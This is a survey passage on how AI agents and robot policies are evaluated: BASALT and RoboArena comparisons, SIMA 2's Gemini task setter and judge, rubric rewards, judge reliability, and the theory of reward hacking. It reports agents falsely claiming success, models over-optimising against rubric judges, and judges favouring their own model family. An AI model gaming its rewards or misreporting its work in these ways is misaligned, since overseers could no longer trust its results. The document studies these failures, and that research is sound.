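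This left 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers. They took 273 hours, about five minutes each, and cost the organisers $14,849, just under five dollars each. The draw rate fell to 28 percent for the cave, 31 percent for the waterfall and 44 percent for the pen and the house. The agents had improved, since all of them could now find their way around, but the new judges may also have been less inclined to call a draw.

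| Player | Average score, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 0.73 |
| Second-placed team | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

Both experts had helped write the dataset paper, so they knew the tasks unusually well. GoUp's agent trailed the weaker expert by more than it led the baseline. Its score of 0.73 can't be compared with the winning score of 0.67 in 2021, because each score is relative to the other players in the same pool.

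The judges also answered more specific questions, such as whether a player had created a waterfall and which player had chosen the better place for it. Milani and colleagues found that GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did, but put them in worse places and took worse pictures. A check for flowing water would not have detected these differences. Random play scored well only on the question of which player did the least harm.

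### Later agents on the same tasks

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer agent called Mirror on the BASALT tasks. One part of Mirror is a video model, trained on recordings of human play, that generates the next frames as they would look if a competent person were playing. The other part predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames. The agent tries them, observes the result, and learns which actions cause which changes. It needs no reward function or human verdicts.

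After five hours of play, Mirror found a cave in 82 percent of attempts and completed the waterfall task in 36 percent. A version that also learned from recorded keystrokes reached 91 and 45 percent, and people scored 95 and 100 percent. No learning agent in the comparison, including both versions of Mirror, completed a pen or a house. The percentages are based on only 11 attempts per task, the number of test worlds in the dataset, so small differences mean little.

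These failures don't show the limit of current AI. Ryu and colleagues compared agents that learn to control the game from its images, and did not include anything like the Gemini 4 agents that defeated Minecraft's dragon. *MineExplorer* (2026) tested multimodal language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on exploration tasks in Minecraft. Most models' success rates fell by around half from the easiest tasks to the hardest.

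Mirror improved on the cave and waterfall tasks through a better model of what people do, as in imitation learning, rather than through judgements of its attempts. Ryu and colleagues also scored success by fixed criteria instead of asking people to compare videos, so we don't know how Mirror's waterfalls would have ranked for beauty.

### RoboArena's blind trials

Two laboratories can't reproduce each other's kitchens, lighting and cameras the way a program can restart a Minecraft world exactly. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) therefore require matched conditions only within a pair of attempts. They took the idea from public leaderboards where people compare chatbots. Seven academic institutions each had one of the robots, a single arm with a gripper and cameras, mounted on a movable table.

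An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives two network addresses without names. The evaluator arranges some objects, types an instruction and runs the first policy until it finishes or runs out of time, then puts everything back as it was and runs the second policy with the same instruction. Atreya and colleagues call the trials double-blind because evaluators don't know whose policies they are judging, and developers can't choose who judges theirs, since the server chooses the pairs at random.

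This design removes a weakness of the live tests in the Playhouse, where people tended to give easier requests to weaker agents. In RoboArena, both policies get the same request from an evaluator who doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator also knows what the instruction meant, whereas a BASALT judge had to interpret somebody else's words. Because the tasks aren't fixed in advance, evaluators can ask for harder things as the robots improve. When one evaluator told a robot to do nothing, the policy that performed best overall still moved.

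### Preference and progress

After each pair of attempts, the evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, states which policy they preferred, and explains the preference in writing. Evaluators decide for themselves what makes one attempt preferable.

In 11 percent of pairs, the evaluator's preference did not agree with the progress scores. Usually the difference was in how the policies did the task. Two policies both took an object out of a bowl and got full marks, but the evaluator preferred the one that set it down on the table beside the bowl, as a person would. Two others both nearly closed a drawer, one directly and one after being distracted by some plastic food. In a few pairs, the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score. Atreya and colleagues recommend publishing rankings based on both measures, because progress scores miss such differences and preferences don't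 show how much of the task the robot completed.

### Why task difficulty upsets the Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each policy a single level of ability, so for any two policies it makes the same prediction on every task. But comparing them on a task that is trivial or hopeless for both gives little information about which is better.

Atreya and colleagues therefore add the difficulty of the task. In their version, policy A succeeds at a task with probability

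sigmoid(skill of A + A's offset for this group of tasks − difficulty of the group).

The offset allows for a policy that is especially good at one group, such as folding cloth. Policy A beats policy B when A succeeds and B fails. Suppose A has skill 1, B has skill 0, and all the offsets are 0. For groups with difficulties of −3, 0.5 and 4, the probabilities are:

| Tasks | A succeeds | B succeeds | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Same result |
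|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 95% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% |
| Middling | 62% | 38% | 38.7% | 14.3% | 47.0% |
| Hard | 5% | 2% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

A has the same advantage over B in all three rows, because when only one of them succeeds, A wins about 2.7 times as often as B. But trials with only one success are rare on easy and hard tasks. If the evaluator chooses at random whenever both succeed or both fail, A wins 62 percent of trials on tasks of middling difficulty and only 51 percent on easy and hard ones.

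Suppose that A happens to meet B mostly on hard tasks, while a third policy, C, meets B on middling ones. C has a skill of 0.8, which is lower than A's, but it wins 60 percent of its trials against B, so the ordinary formula would rank it above A. Random pairing eventually evens out such differences in task difficulty, but 612 comparisons among seven policies give only about 29 per pair.

The task-aware method doesn't need anyone to label tasks as easy or hard. It starts with rough guesses for the skills and difficulties and estimates how likely each trial is to belong to each group. It then adjusts the guesses to make the observed results more probable, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. With the default 60 groups, it has to estimate more than 500 numbers from 612 comparisons, so it needs penalties that keep the skills and offsets close to zero. The published formula for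 draws is also odd, because it makes a draw most likely on tasks of middling difficulty and gives probabilities for a win, a loss and a draw that don't add up to 1. The method is better regarded as a practical way of ranking policies than as a realistic account of how evaluators reach their verdicts.

### The reference ranking and where its tasks came from

To test the rankings, Atreya and colleagues needed a reference ranking close to the true one. After each of the 612 comparisons, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task and scored their progress. This made 612 × 7 = 4,284 attempts, and Atreya and colleagues used the average progress scores to produce the reference ranking.

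The task-aware ranking matched this reference better than Elo or ordinary Bradley-Terry did, and all three matched it better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons, or 200 attempts, were enough for a good ranking, and more comparisons improved it. Simply averaging the progress scores from the paired trials also worked well.

The comparisons' advantage over the fixed test is less impressive than it looks, because the reference consists of the evaluators' own tasks. The same people, rooms and instructions produced both the comparisons and the reference, and 1,224 of the 4,284 attempts, or 29 percent, appear in both, so the two were likely to agree. The 17 fixed tasks came from elsewhere and might have done better against a reference built from, say, requests in people's homes.

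The experiment shows that a small number of paired trials can replace an exhaustive test of the same tasks, which saves a great deal of work. It also shows that 17 tasks from one source can differ from what people at seven institutions ask for. It can't show that RoboArena gives a more accurate ranking in general. A fairer test would compare both methods with a reference from an institution that took no part in the paired trials.

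Simulations provide some independent support for RoboArena's ranking. *MESA* (2026) retrained several of the same kinds of policy on its own simulated tasks and found broadly the same order, with one pair swapped. NVIDIA says the ranking from its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlates strongly with RoboArena's.

RoboArena uses only one type of robot arm. *RoboColosseum* (2026) lists this as a limit, along with the difficulty of finding out why a policy fails when evaluators change the objects, the lighting and the instruction all at once. Its own benchmark uses paired trials only in one open track. Jangir et al. (2026), in *RobotArena ∞*, move the trials into simulation, so people only compare the results and no longer have to arrange scenes or supervise a robot.

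### RoboArena as a public contest

RoboArena has grown considerably since the first experiment. According to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), the data released on 17 July 2026 contained 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 attempts. Companies now compete for first place. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that a model from Spirit AI, with 1,924 points, overtook one from Nvidia, with 1,881, after two days. If the points follow the usual chess scale, a 43-point lead means Spirit's model would win about 56 percent of its trials against Nvidia's.

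The original paper had not tested what dishonest evaluators could do. In June 2026, Pertsch wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the project had found some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a commentary on the affair, adds that some teams that had volunteered to evaluate policies often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. The leaderboard now marks models with few trials, and Spirit's model was among those with a low-confidence score.

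Unfinished trials can bias a ranking even if every verdict is honest. Suppose two equally good policies meet 100 times and each wins 50. If an evaluator recognises one policy and abandons half of the trials that policy is losing, its record becomes 50 wins and 25 losses, which corresponds to a lead of 120 points on the chess rating scale. Blinding is meant to prevent this, but a developer who also evaluates might recognise a policy by the way it moves. RoboArena's credit system gives many evaluators a stake in the outcome, because each evaluation they run earns them a trial of their own policy. BASALT's paid judges had no such stake, though some were careless.

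### Rank and success

A high rank doesn't mean that an agent can do the task. Ryu and colleagues also applied their fixed criteria to GoUp's agent, which makes it possible to set its success rates beside the ratings from the 2022 judges:

| Task | GoUp's rating | Experts' ratings | GoUp's success rate | People's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0.31 | 1.94 and 2.52 | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 1.21 | 1.94 and 2.42 | 36% | 100% |
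| Animal pen | 0.28 | 2.46 and 2.52 | 18% | 95% |
| House | 1.11 | 2.28 and 2.34 | 91% | 100% |

GoUp's ratings for the waterfall and the house are nearly the same, even though it usually failed at the first and nearly always succeeded at the second. This is because the rating measures performance relative to rivals, and GoUp was well ahead of them on both tasks. On the house task, GoUp's scripts met the criteria almost as often as people did, but the judges clearly preferred the experts' houses, a difference that success rates don't capture.

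Judges sometimes choose between two failures. One BASALT judge complained that the player on the left couldn't even climb a mountain, and preferred the other, who hadn't finished the task either but at least knew how to move around. In a RoboArena trial, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver as instructed, and the evaluator chose the one that had dropped the cloth near a banana. Both verdicts are sensible and help rank the agents, but a leaderboard records them the same way as a choice between two excellent attempts.

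Side-by-side comparisons don't show how often a policy succeeds. The best policy in RoboArena's first ranking, π0-FAST, succeeded in 98 of 420 trials (23 percent) on one part of NVIDIA's simulated benchmark, and another of the original seven succeeded in under 6 percent, though success rates on a real arm may differ. Including people in the comparisons helps, as BASALT did with two experts, because it shows how far the agents are from human performance. RoboArena's first pool contained only AI policies, but a person operating the arm by remote control could have served the same purpose. A buyer would still need to know how often the robot finishes the job.

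## Experiments with AI models as task setters and judges

RoboArena can run only as many trials as its human evaluators have time for. Several research groups have tried using AI models instead of people to set tasks, judge the results, or both.

Early AI judges measured how well images matched a sentence. In MineDojo (2022), a collection of Minecraft tasks, one neural network turned the instruction into a list of numbers and another did the same for a clip of the game. The agent earned more reward when the two lists were more alike. Later systems asked a model that handles both text and images whether the agent had completed the task, or which of two attempts was better.

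A program can produce endless tasks at the right level of difficulty, but most will be dull variations, such as picking up three sticks and then four, so the hard part of setting tasks is choosing among them. OMNI (2023) used a language model to stand in for people's sense of what is interesting, and picked new tasks at the edge of what the agent could do. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC (2025), also had models write the environments in code.

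DeepMind's *SIMA 2*, from December 2025, is the most useful case because it combines human and AI task setters with human, AI and programmed judges. The agent is a Google Gemini Flash-Lite model that the team trained further on recordings of people playing commercial video games and using research environments such as the Playhouse. It sees the screen and uses the keyboard and mouse as a player would.

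### Tasks from people, verdicts from code

For reinforcement learning, the team placed participants at random points in a game and asked them to explore the surroundings and suggest several tasks a player could do from there. Each training task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction, and a verifier, which is code that checks whether the agent has done the task. To get more tasks, the team ran its verifiers over all its recordings of human play, found moments when somebody had completed a task, and paired each with a nearby game state. It then dropped the tasks that people couldn't finish within a time limit.

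This is the strongest case for using code. People supply the ideas, which programmers would soon run out of, and a program judges the results the same way every time, with almost no further effort. Unlike the Playhouse's reward model, a verifier that checks the player's inventory for wood needs no new human marks when the agent's behaviour changes.

The drawback is that the agent can train on a suggested task only if a programmer can write code to check whether the task has been done. This allows "gather wood" but rules out "make the camp look welcoming".

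In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to human players. The improvement was about the same on tasks checked by programs as on tasks judged by people. This is reassuring, because an agent that had only learned to satisfy the programs' checks would have improved less in the human ratings. But SIMA 2 is also built on a much more capable model, and *SIMA 2* doesn't compare the agent's success in games before and after reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much the human-suggested tasks contributed.

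### Three ways of checking a game

The team used three kinds of evaluation, which cover different tasks:

| Source of the verdict | Tasks it suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Game state, such as the positions of objects | Lifting a cube, watering a plant | Commercial games generally don't reveal this information |
| A program that reads text and colours on the screen, or the agent's key presses | Opening a menu, collecting an item that brings up a message | The result must leave a trace that a programmer can describe |
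| Five people who each watch the video | Anything that viewers can recognise | Cost, and disagreement between raters |

Reading the screen works around the lack of game data, but a message can also appear by accident. An agent that wanders through menus will sometimes open the right one and immediately leave it. The team therefore required the text to stay on the screen for several seconds. For some tasks it also limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing, to test whether the agent had recognised that the task was done. The team revised these rules after its work on SIMA 1, much as a designer revises a reward function after watching an agent's behaviour.

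### Gemini as setter and judge

The last experiments used Gemini models in place of the participants and the verifiers. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve from its current situation. The agent tries the task, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the setter can identify which skills are still weak and propose more practice in them.

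The team wrote the rubric by adjusting the judge's instructions until its scores matched human choices between pairs of attempts in a small set of recordings. *SIMA 2* gives no figure for how well the final scores agreed with people's judgements.

The approach relies on tasks being easier to judge than to do. Without the extra training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2 percent of the programmatically checked tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 percent. A model that can hardly play may still recognise good play, but this needs to be checked.

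The main test was in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, which the team had kept out of all earlier training. The team first used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, going to sleep in the shelter and opening a workshop hut's menu. At the start, the agent scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

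The evidence for these improvements varies:

| Experiment | Reported result | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks in ASKA | Every task above the success threshold | The Gemini judge that supplied the training scores |
| Tasks proposed by Gemini in ASKA | The agent got much further in the game and built a shelter within an hour | People gave the instructions, and the game showed the progress |
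| Photorealistic scenes | Gains of 25 points or more on many practised tasks, and higher scores on most new ones | The Gemini judge |

Neither people nor programmed checks confirmed the result on the fixed tasks. The team had such checks for some ASKA tasks and used them to compare SIMA 1 with SIMA 2, but reports no results from them for the agent after its practice. The comparison with human players is also hard to interpret. Since the rubric takes points off for unnecessary actions, a player who looked around on the way to the berries could complete the task and still score lower than the agent.

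The shelter is better evidence, because a lenient AI judge cannot make one appear in the game. To build one, a player has to collect materials, craft tools and use menus that SIMA 2 could not handle before. The researchers chose the instructions and apparently knew which agent they were instructing. Even so, the agent had clearly learned real skills from tasks and verdicts that came only from Gemini.

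For the photorealistic scenes, the team used Genie 3, a model that generates an explorable world as the player moves through it. Such a world has no hidden record of where things are, so a human or AI judge can assess the result only by looking at the images. AI judges are most useful in settings like this, but their judgements are also hardest to check.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A single score for a whole attempt leaves a lot to the judge. Many developers now split it into a rubric, a list of separate criteria with points attached. In the usual version, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, an AI judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and

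reward = (points for good features present + points for faults avoided) / (total points).

For the request to bring a cup, a rubric might give 5 points if the cup is within reach, 3 if it is upright, and 2 if the agent spilled nothing. An empty cup delivered within reach but on its side scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Whoever writes the rubric still has to foresee the criteria, as with a reward function, but can write them in ordinary words and let the judge decide what "within reach" means for a person in bed.

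Language models usually write the rubrics too, and they make characteristic mistakes. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found that their models often added requirements the user had never stated, as Chen and colleagues also saw when models wrote tests for programs. When several criteria depended on the same early step, the agent lost points several times for one mistake. When a model wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in the same step, it tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues therefore have the model write the rubric before it sees the attempt. They also mark some criteria as conditional, for requests such as buying organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none. They estimate informally that better rubrics produced about half of the total improvement in their judge's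 agreement with people.

The judge can also misapply a good rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics to train small language models on medical and scientific questions, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models from different companies. As the judge, GPT-4o mini wrongly marked about 10 percent of all criteria as met in medicine and 20 percent in science. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did so for about 5 percent in both fields.

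Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted some 53,000 undeserved credits that the two judges gave during training. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In the rest, the answer was on topic but didn't make the required point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same for both judges. The three reference models also make mistakes, though they agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

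Rubric scores count only the criteria that someone wrote down. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubrics, but without the rubrics they preferred the answers the model gave before training. Training made the model cover more of the listed points, but its answers became less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. This is a form of over-optimisation, and using a better judge did not prevent it.

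### AI verdicts compared with expert verdicts

These results concern written answers. An agent's attempt is harder to judge because it may consist of hundreds of screenshots and actions, only one of which shows the mistake. Three studies have compared AI and human judgements of agents that use websites or computers.

*AgentRewardBench* tested 12 AI judges against experts' verdicts on web agents. None of the judges had a precision above 70 percent, which means that at least three in ten of the attempts they passed were failures. The rule-based checks had a precision of 84 percent but passed only 56 percent of the real successes. One rule rejected a sentence naming Acadia National Park as the closest national park to Portland, because it accepted only the park's name.

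These errors reversed one ranking. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-VL, by 42 percent to 33. The AI judge put Qwen slightly ahead, by 53 percent to 50, and so did the rules, by 30 percent to 26.

A common error was to believe the agent's own account. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this. In another case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge recorded a purchase. A person can make these mistakes too, but someone watching the screen is less likely to be misled by what the agent wrote.

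The judges in that study used models from 2024 and early 2025. Rosset and colleagues built a more careful AI judge, which they call the Universal Verifier. It picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion of the rubric, and relies on them over the agent's claims when the two conflict. It gives one score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got the result. An agent that does everything right until a website requires a password can get full marks for its work and still fail on the result.

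Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The Universal Verifier gave the same verdict as the company's own annotators on 81 percent of 140 attempts. With these numbers of passes and failures, about 47 percent agreement would be expected by chance, so κ = (0.81 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) = 0.64. The same attempts went to two earlier judges:

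| Judge | Failures it passed | Successes it rejected | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

A newer model made WebVoyager's judge stricter but only slightly better at telling successes from failures. Most of the Universal Verifier's advantage came from how it selects and uses evidence.

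Which judge is best depends on how it will be used. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts succeed, which is close to the actual share here. WebVoyager's original judge would pass about 46 of the successes and 18 of the failures, giving an estimated success rate of 64 percent, close to the true 60. The Universal Verifier would pass 41 successes and hardly any failures, giving an estimate of 41 percent. But if a developer trained an agent on the attempts that passed, 28 percent of the examples from WebVoyager's judge would be failures, compared with about 1 percent from the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier's low estimate is easy to correct with Rogan and Gladen's formula if the error rates are known, whereas removing the failures from the training examples would require judging them again.

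Rosset and colleagues also had outside annotators judge 106 attempts, first without seeing the AI's verdict and then with it. Agreement between the annotators and the AI rose from a κ of 0.39 to 0.63. The annotators changed about one in six of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, after the AI had pointed out a fault. Rosset and colleagues think the annotators had missed these faults, which is plausible because a wrong detail in one of many screenshots is easy to overlook. However, people may also defer to a confident explanation, and nobody gave the disputed cases to a fresh judge. Their claim that the AI agrees with people as often as people agree with each other (κ between 0.53 and 0.57) therefore depends on which human verdicts one uses.

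The largest comparison is in NVIDIA's *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and 25 annotators and reviewers worked through attempts at the tasks. For each step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether the step completed the subgoal. This took more than 5,000 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged all 305 attempts for about $250, or 82 cents each.

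The scores below are macro-F1. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the score, and a rare answer has as much weight as a common one. The human column shows how well a second person's answers matched the first person's.

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did this step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
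| Did this step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The AI judge was thus almost as good as a person at recognising a finished subgoal but much worse at recognising progress towards one. This matters for methods like the one in the Playhouse, where the reward came from marks of progress, because an AI model making those marks would have been doing the part of judging that such models do worst.

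The judge also rarely recognised that a step was impossible, for instance because the menu option did not exist. It marked steps as impossible in 5 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for the annotators, and did so even less often when it reasoned more. Such a judge will penalise agents for failing at steps that nobody could have completed.

AI judges vary in how lenient they are. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and an AI judge applied the same rubrics to 100 attempts and agreed exactly on 92 percent of the items. When they disagreed, the AI most often gave full marks where the psychologists gave half. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern with partly met criteria. But in *iOSWorld*, the AI judge was too lenient in 79 disputed cases and too strict in 69, so a judge needs to be tested before anyone assumes that it errs in one direction.

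### Judges that create the situation

All these judges read a finished recording, which may not contain what they need. If nobody insults a character in a simulated family, the judge can't tell how that character handles insults. In June 2026, Ryu, Kim and colleagues at the games company KRAFTON tried giving the judge a part in the simulation, which was set in a household of five computer-controlled characters (*Online Agent-as-a-Judge*).

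Game designers wrote 32 criteria, including whether a character keeps a promise, comforts someone in distress or responds sensibly when someone cheats at a game. For each criterion, the AI judge picks a family member to play, plans a situation, and brings it about by talking and acting like any other character. To test whether a character follows through, it might ask for a cup of coffee and check that the character actually brings it, since agreeing to do so isn't enough. The judge can read background information, such as relationships and recent conversations, but can't change the world directly.

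A judge that sets up the test can give away the answer. For example, if the judge warns a child that a knife is dangerous, the test can no longer show whether the parent would have done so. A second model therefore checks each planned situation and rejects those in which the judge demonstrates or hints at the desired behaviour.

The researchers compared this judge with two others that used the same model and scoring rules. One read the recording once, and the other could search it.

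| Judge | Criteria with a pass or fail verdict | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the recording | 56% | 33% |
| Searches the recording | 54% | 40% |
| Takes part in the simulation | 92% | 70% |

The agreement figures count every "insufficient evidence" as a mismatch, so they partly repeat the first column. If each judge reached a verdict as often on the cases people had labelled as it did overall, then when it gave a verdict, the judge that searched the recording agreed with the human labels about 75 percent of the time, and the judge that took part about 76 percent. The judge that took part therefore seems to have done better almost entirely because it had enough evidence to reach a verdict more often. Its advantage was largest for conflict, where its agreement was 96 percent, compared with 17 percent for the judge that searched.

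Taking part also helped the judge find failures. It caught 60 percent of those people had identified, while the judges given recordings caught 8 and 32 percent. Its agreement was only 33 percent on memory, because the evidence was scattered over a long history. A full round of 32 criteria took about 21 minutes, compared with roughly an hour of a designer's attention.

Unlike the Standardised Test Suite and setter-replay, this judge can respond to what the agent does. It also sets tasks, so its choice of situations is now part of the measurement. The designers still decided what to test, which is probably the part that most needs a person.

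### Judges related to the agent

When SIMA 2 practised in ASKA, the task setter, the agent and the judge were all Gemini models. The judge may therefore overrate the work of related models or make the same mistakes as they do. These are separate problems, and there is more evidence about the first.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) favour answers from their own family. Each family judged pairs of written answers from all four, but no model judged its own answers. Qwen gave the best answers and the other judges preferred them too, so the researchers measured favouritism by comparing different judges on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0 percent of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The average difference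 across the four families was 6.7 points, and it did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human preferences.

Familiarity seems to explain much of this effect. Models could more easily predict answers from their own family, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61 percent. The models were from 2024 and were not very good judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's verdict in 55 percent of cases.

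Newer models show the same tendency when they judge agents. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested four judges on agents that handle customer complaints. Each judge favoured its own model family, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents more generously than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap between the two judges was three quarters of a point larger for Claude agents than for other agents, on a seven-point scale. That comparison can't show which judge was more accurate. The ranking of the agents stayed nearly the same, so this favouritism may matter less for choosing between agents than for claims about how good one of them is.

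These studies don't apply directly to SIMA 2. Its judge scores gameplay video, and the agent's key presses have no model-family style that would make them easier to predict. The more likely danger is that the agent and the judge share a misunderstanding. If Gemini misidentifies another object as a rain collector, the agent may walk up to that object and the judge may give it full marks. More practice would then reinforce the mistake. No experiment has measured how often this happens in ASKA.

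A judge from another company would help with favouritism, but perhaps not much with shared mistakes. Kohli's nine models came from seven companies but were still worth only about two independent votes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also suggests that AI judges share mistakes. AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. The AI judges' ratings of wordiness also followed the length of the text much more closely than people's did.

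### Checking the judge

One reply to the objection is to calibrate the AI judge against human verdicts, as SIMA 2's team did when it wrote the rubric. This can correct a judge that is generally too generous or puts too much weight on speed. Unfamiliar behaviour remains a problem, as it was for the Playhouse's reward model, and an agent that practises in a new game will produce a lot of it. The people should give their verdicts before they see the AI's, since the annotators in the study by Rosset and colleagues agreed with the AI's verdict much more readily after seeing it.

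Another reply is to give the judge information that the agent doesn't have. Game state would show whether the object was a rain collector. In the BIRD study, a robot pressed too hard on a patient's arm, which viewers could not see on video but a force sensor would have detected. This works only where such information exists, and extra material can distract a judge. In *AgentRewardBench*, GPT-4o mini's precision fell slightly, from 64.5 percent with the final screenshot to 62.1 percent with both the screenshot and a text description of the page.

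Human spot checks need little labour and no special access. For *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training data for computer-using agents, people reviewed 100 attempts that an AI judge had passed, without seeing its verdicts. They judged 87 to be successes, which puts the true share of successes among passed attempts between about 79 and 92 percent. This kind of check shows how many failures get into the training data, but not how many successes the judge rejected. Rejecting successes was by far the more common error for the Universal Verifier, so people should also review a sample of the rejected attempts.

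Such checks would use only a small part of the savings. Reviewing one task in twenty would take 75 to 300 hours if each took the 5 to 20 hours that NVIDIA's annotators needed for detailed labels, and a simple pass or fail would take far less. DeepMind was already paying for five ratings per video in six other games. Collecting the same ratings for a sample of ASKA videos from before and after the practice would have shown whether people could see the improvement indicated by Gemini's judgements.

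## Theory and experiments on optimising an imperfect judge

When SIMA 2 practised in ASKA, its scores came from the judge it was learning to satisfy, so higher scores could mean that it was playing better, exploiting the judge's mistakes, or both. The same doubt applies to a reward model trained on human verdicts, and to the people who gave those verdicts. Training can exploit flaws in a reward function written by a programmer, and both theory and experiment suggest that using judgement instead mostly moves those flaws into the judge rather than removing them.

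### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Call what people want the true reward, and whatever training uses in its place the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy can mislead. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

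J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The table compares three policies (the last is not in their example) under two proxies, one that counts only the attic and one that counts the attic and the bedroom.

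| What the robot cleans each day | True reward | Attic proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The kitchen, and the attic nine days in ten | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The attic proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning one room above cleaning two. The attic-and-bedroom proxy doesn't have this problem as long as the robot does the same thing every day. But if the robot can act at random, this proxy is also hackable, because it ranks the first policy above the third.

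The main theorem generalises this failure. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, roughly a region where all the action probabilities can vary slightly. Then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same total reward. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and that the agent can reach every state. Policies and rewards may depend on the current state but not on earlier ones.

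The proof rests on the fact that a policy's expected total is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Unless two rewards agree completely, some change of behaviour leaves the proxy's total the same and raises the true one. A slight further change can then lower the proxy without using up that gain. In the example, cleaning the kitchen adds 1 to the true reward and nothing to the proxy, and skipping the attic one day in ten takes 0.1 from each.

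The theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the proxy's best, so considering only good policies doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that isn't just the true reward in another form, though it may be hard to find. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is safe for a robot that does the same thing every day. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy fails, because it scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, higher than the kitchen alone.

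The proof holds regardless of where the proxy's numbers come from. A reward model trained on a million verdicts assigns numbers to states and actions, just as a hand-written rule does. The Playhouse network scored the whole episode so far, but that history can be treated as part of the state. A learned reward model is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as its users would, and the same is true of the average verdict of human judges who sometimes make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

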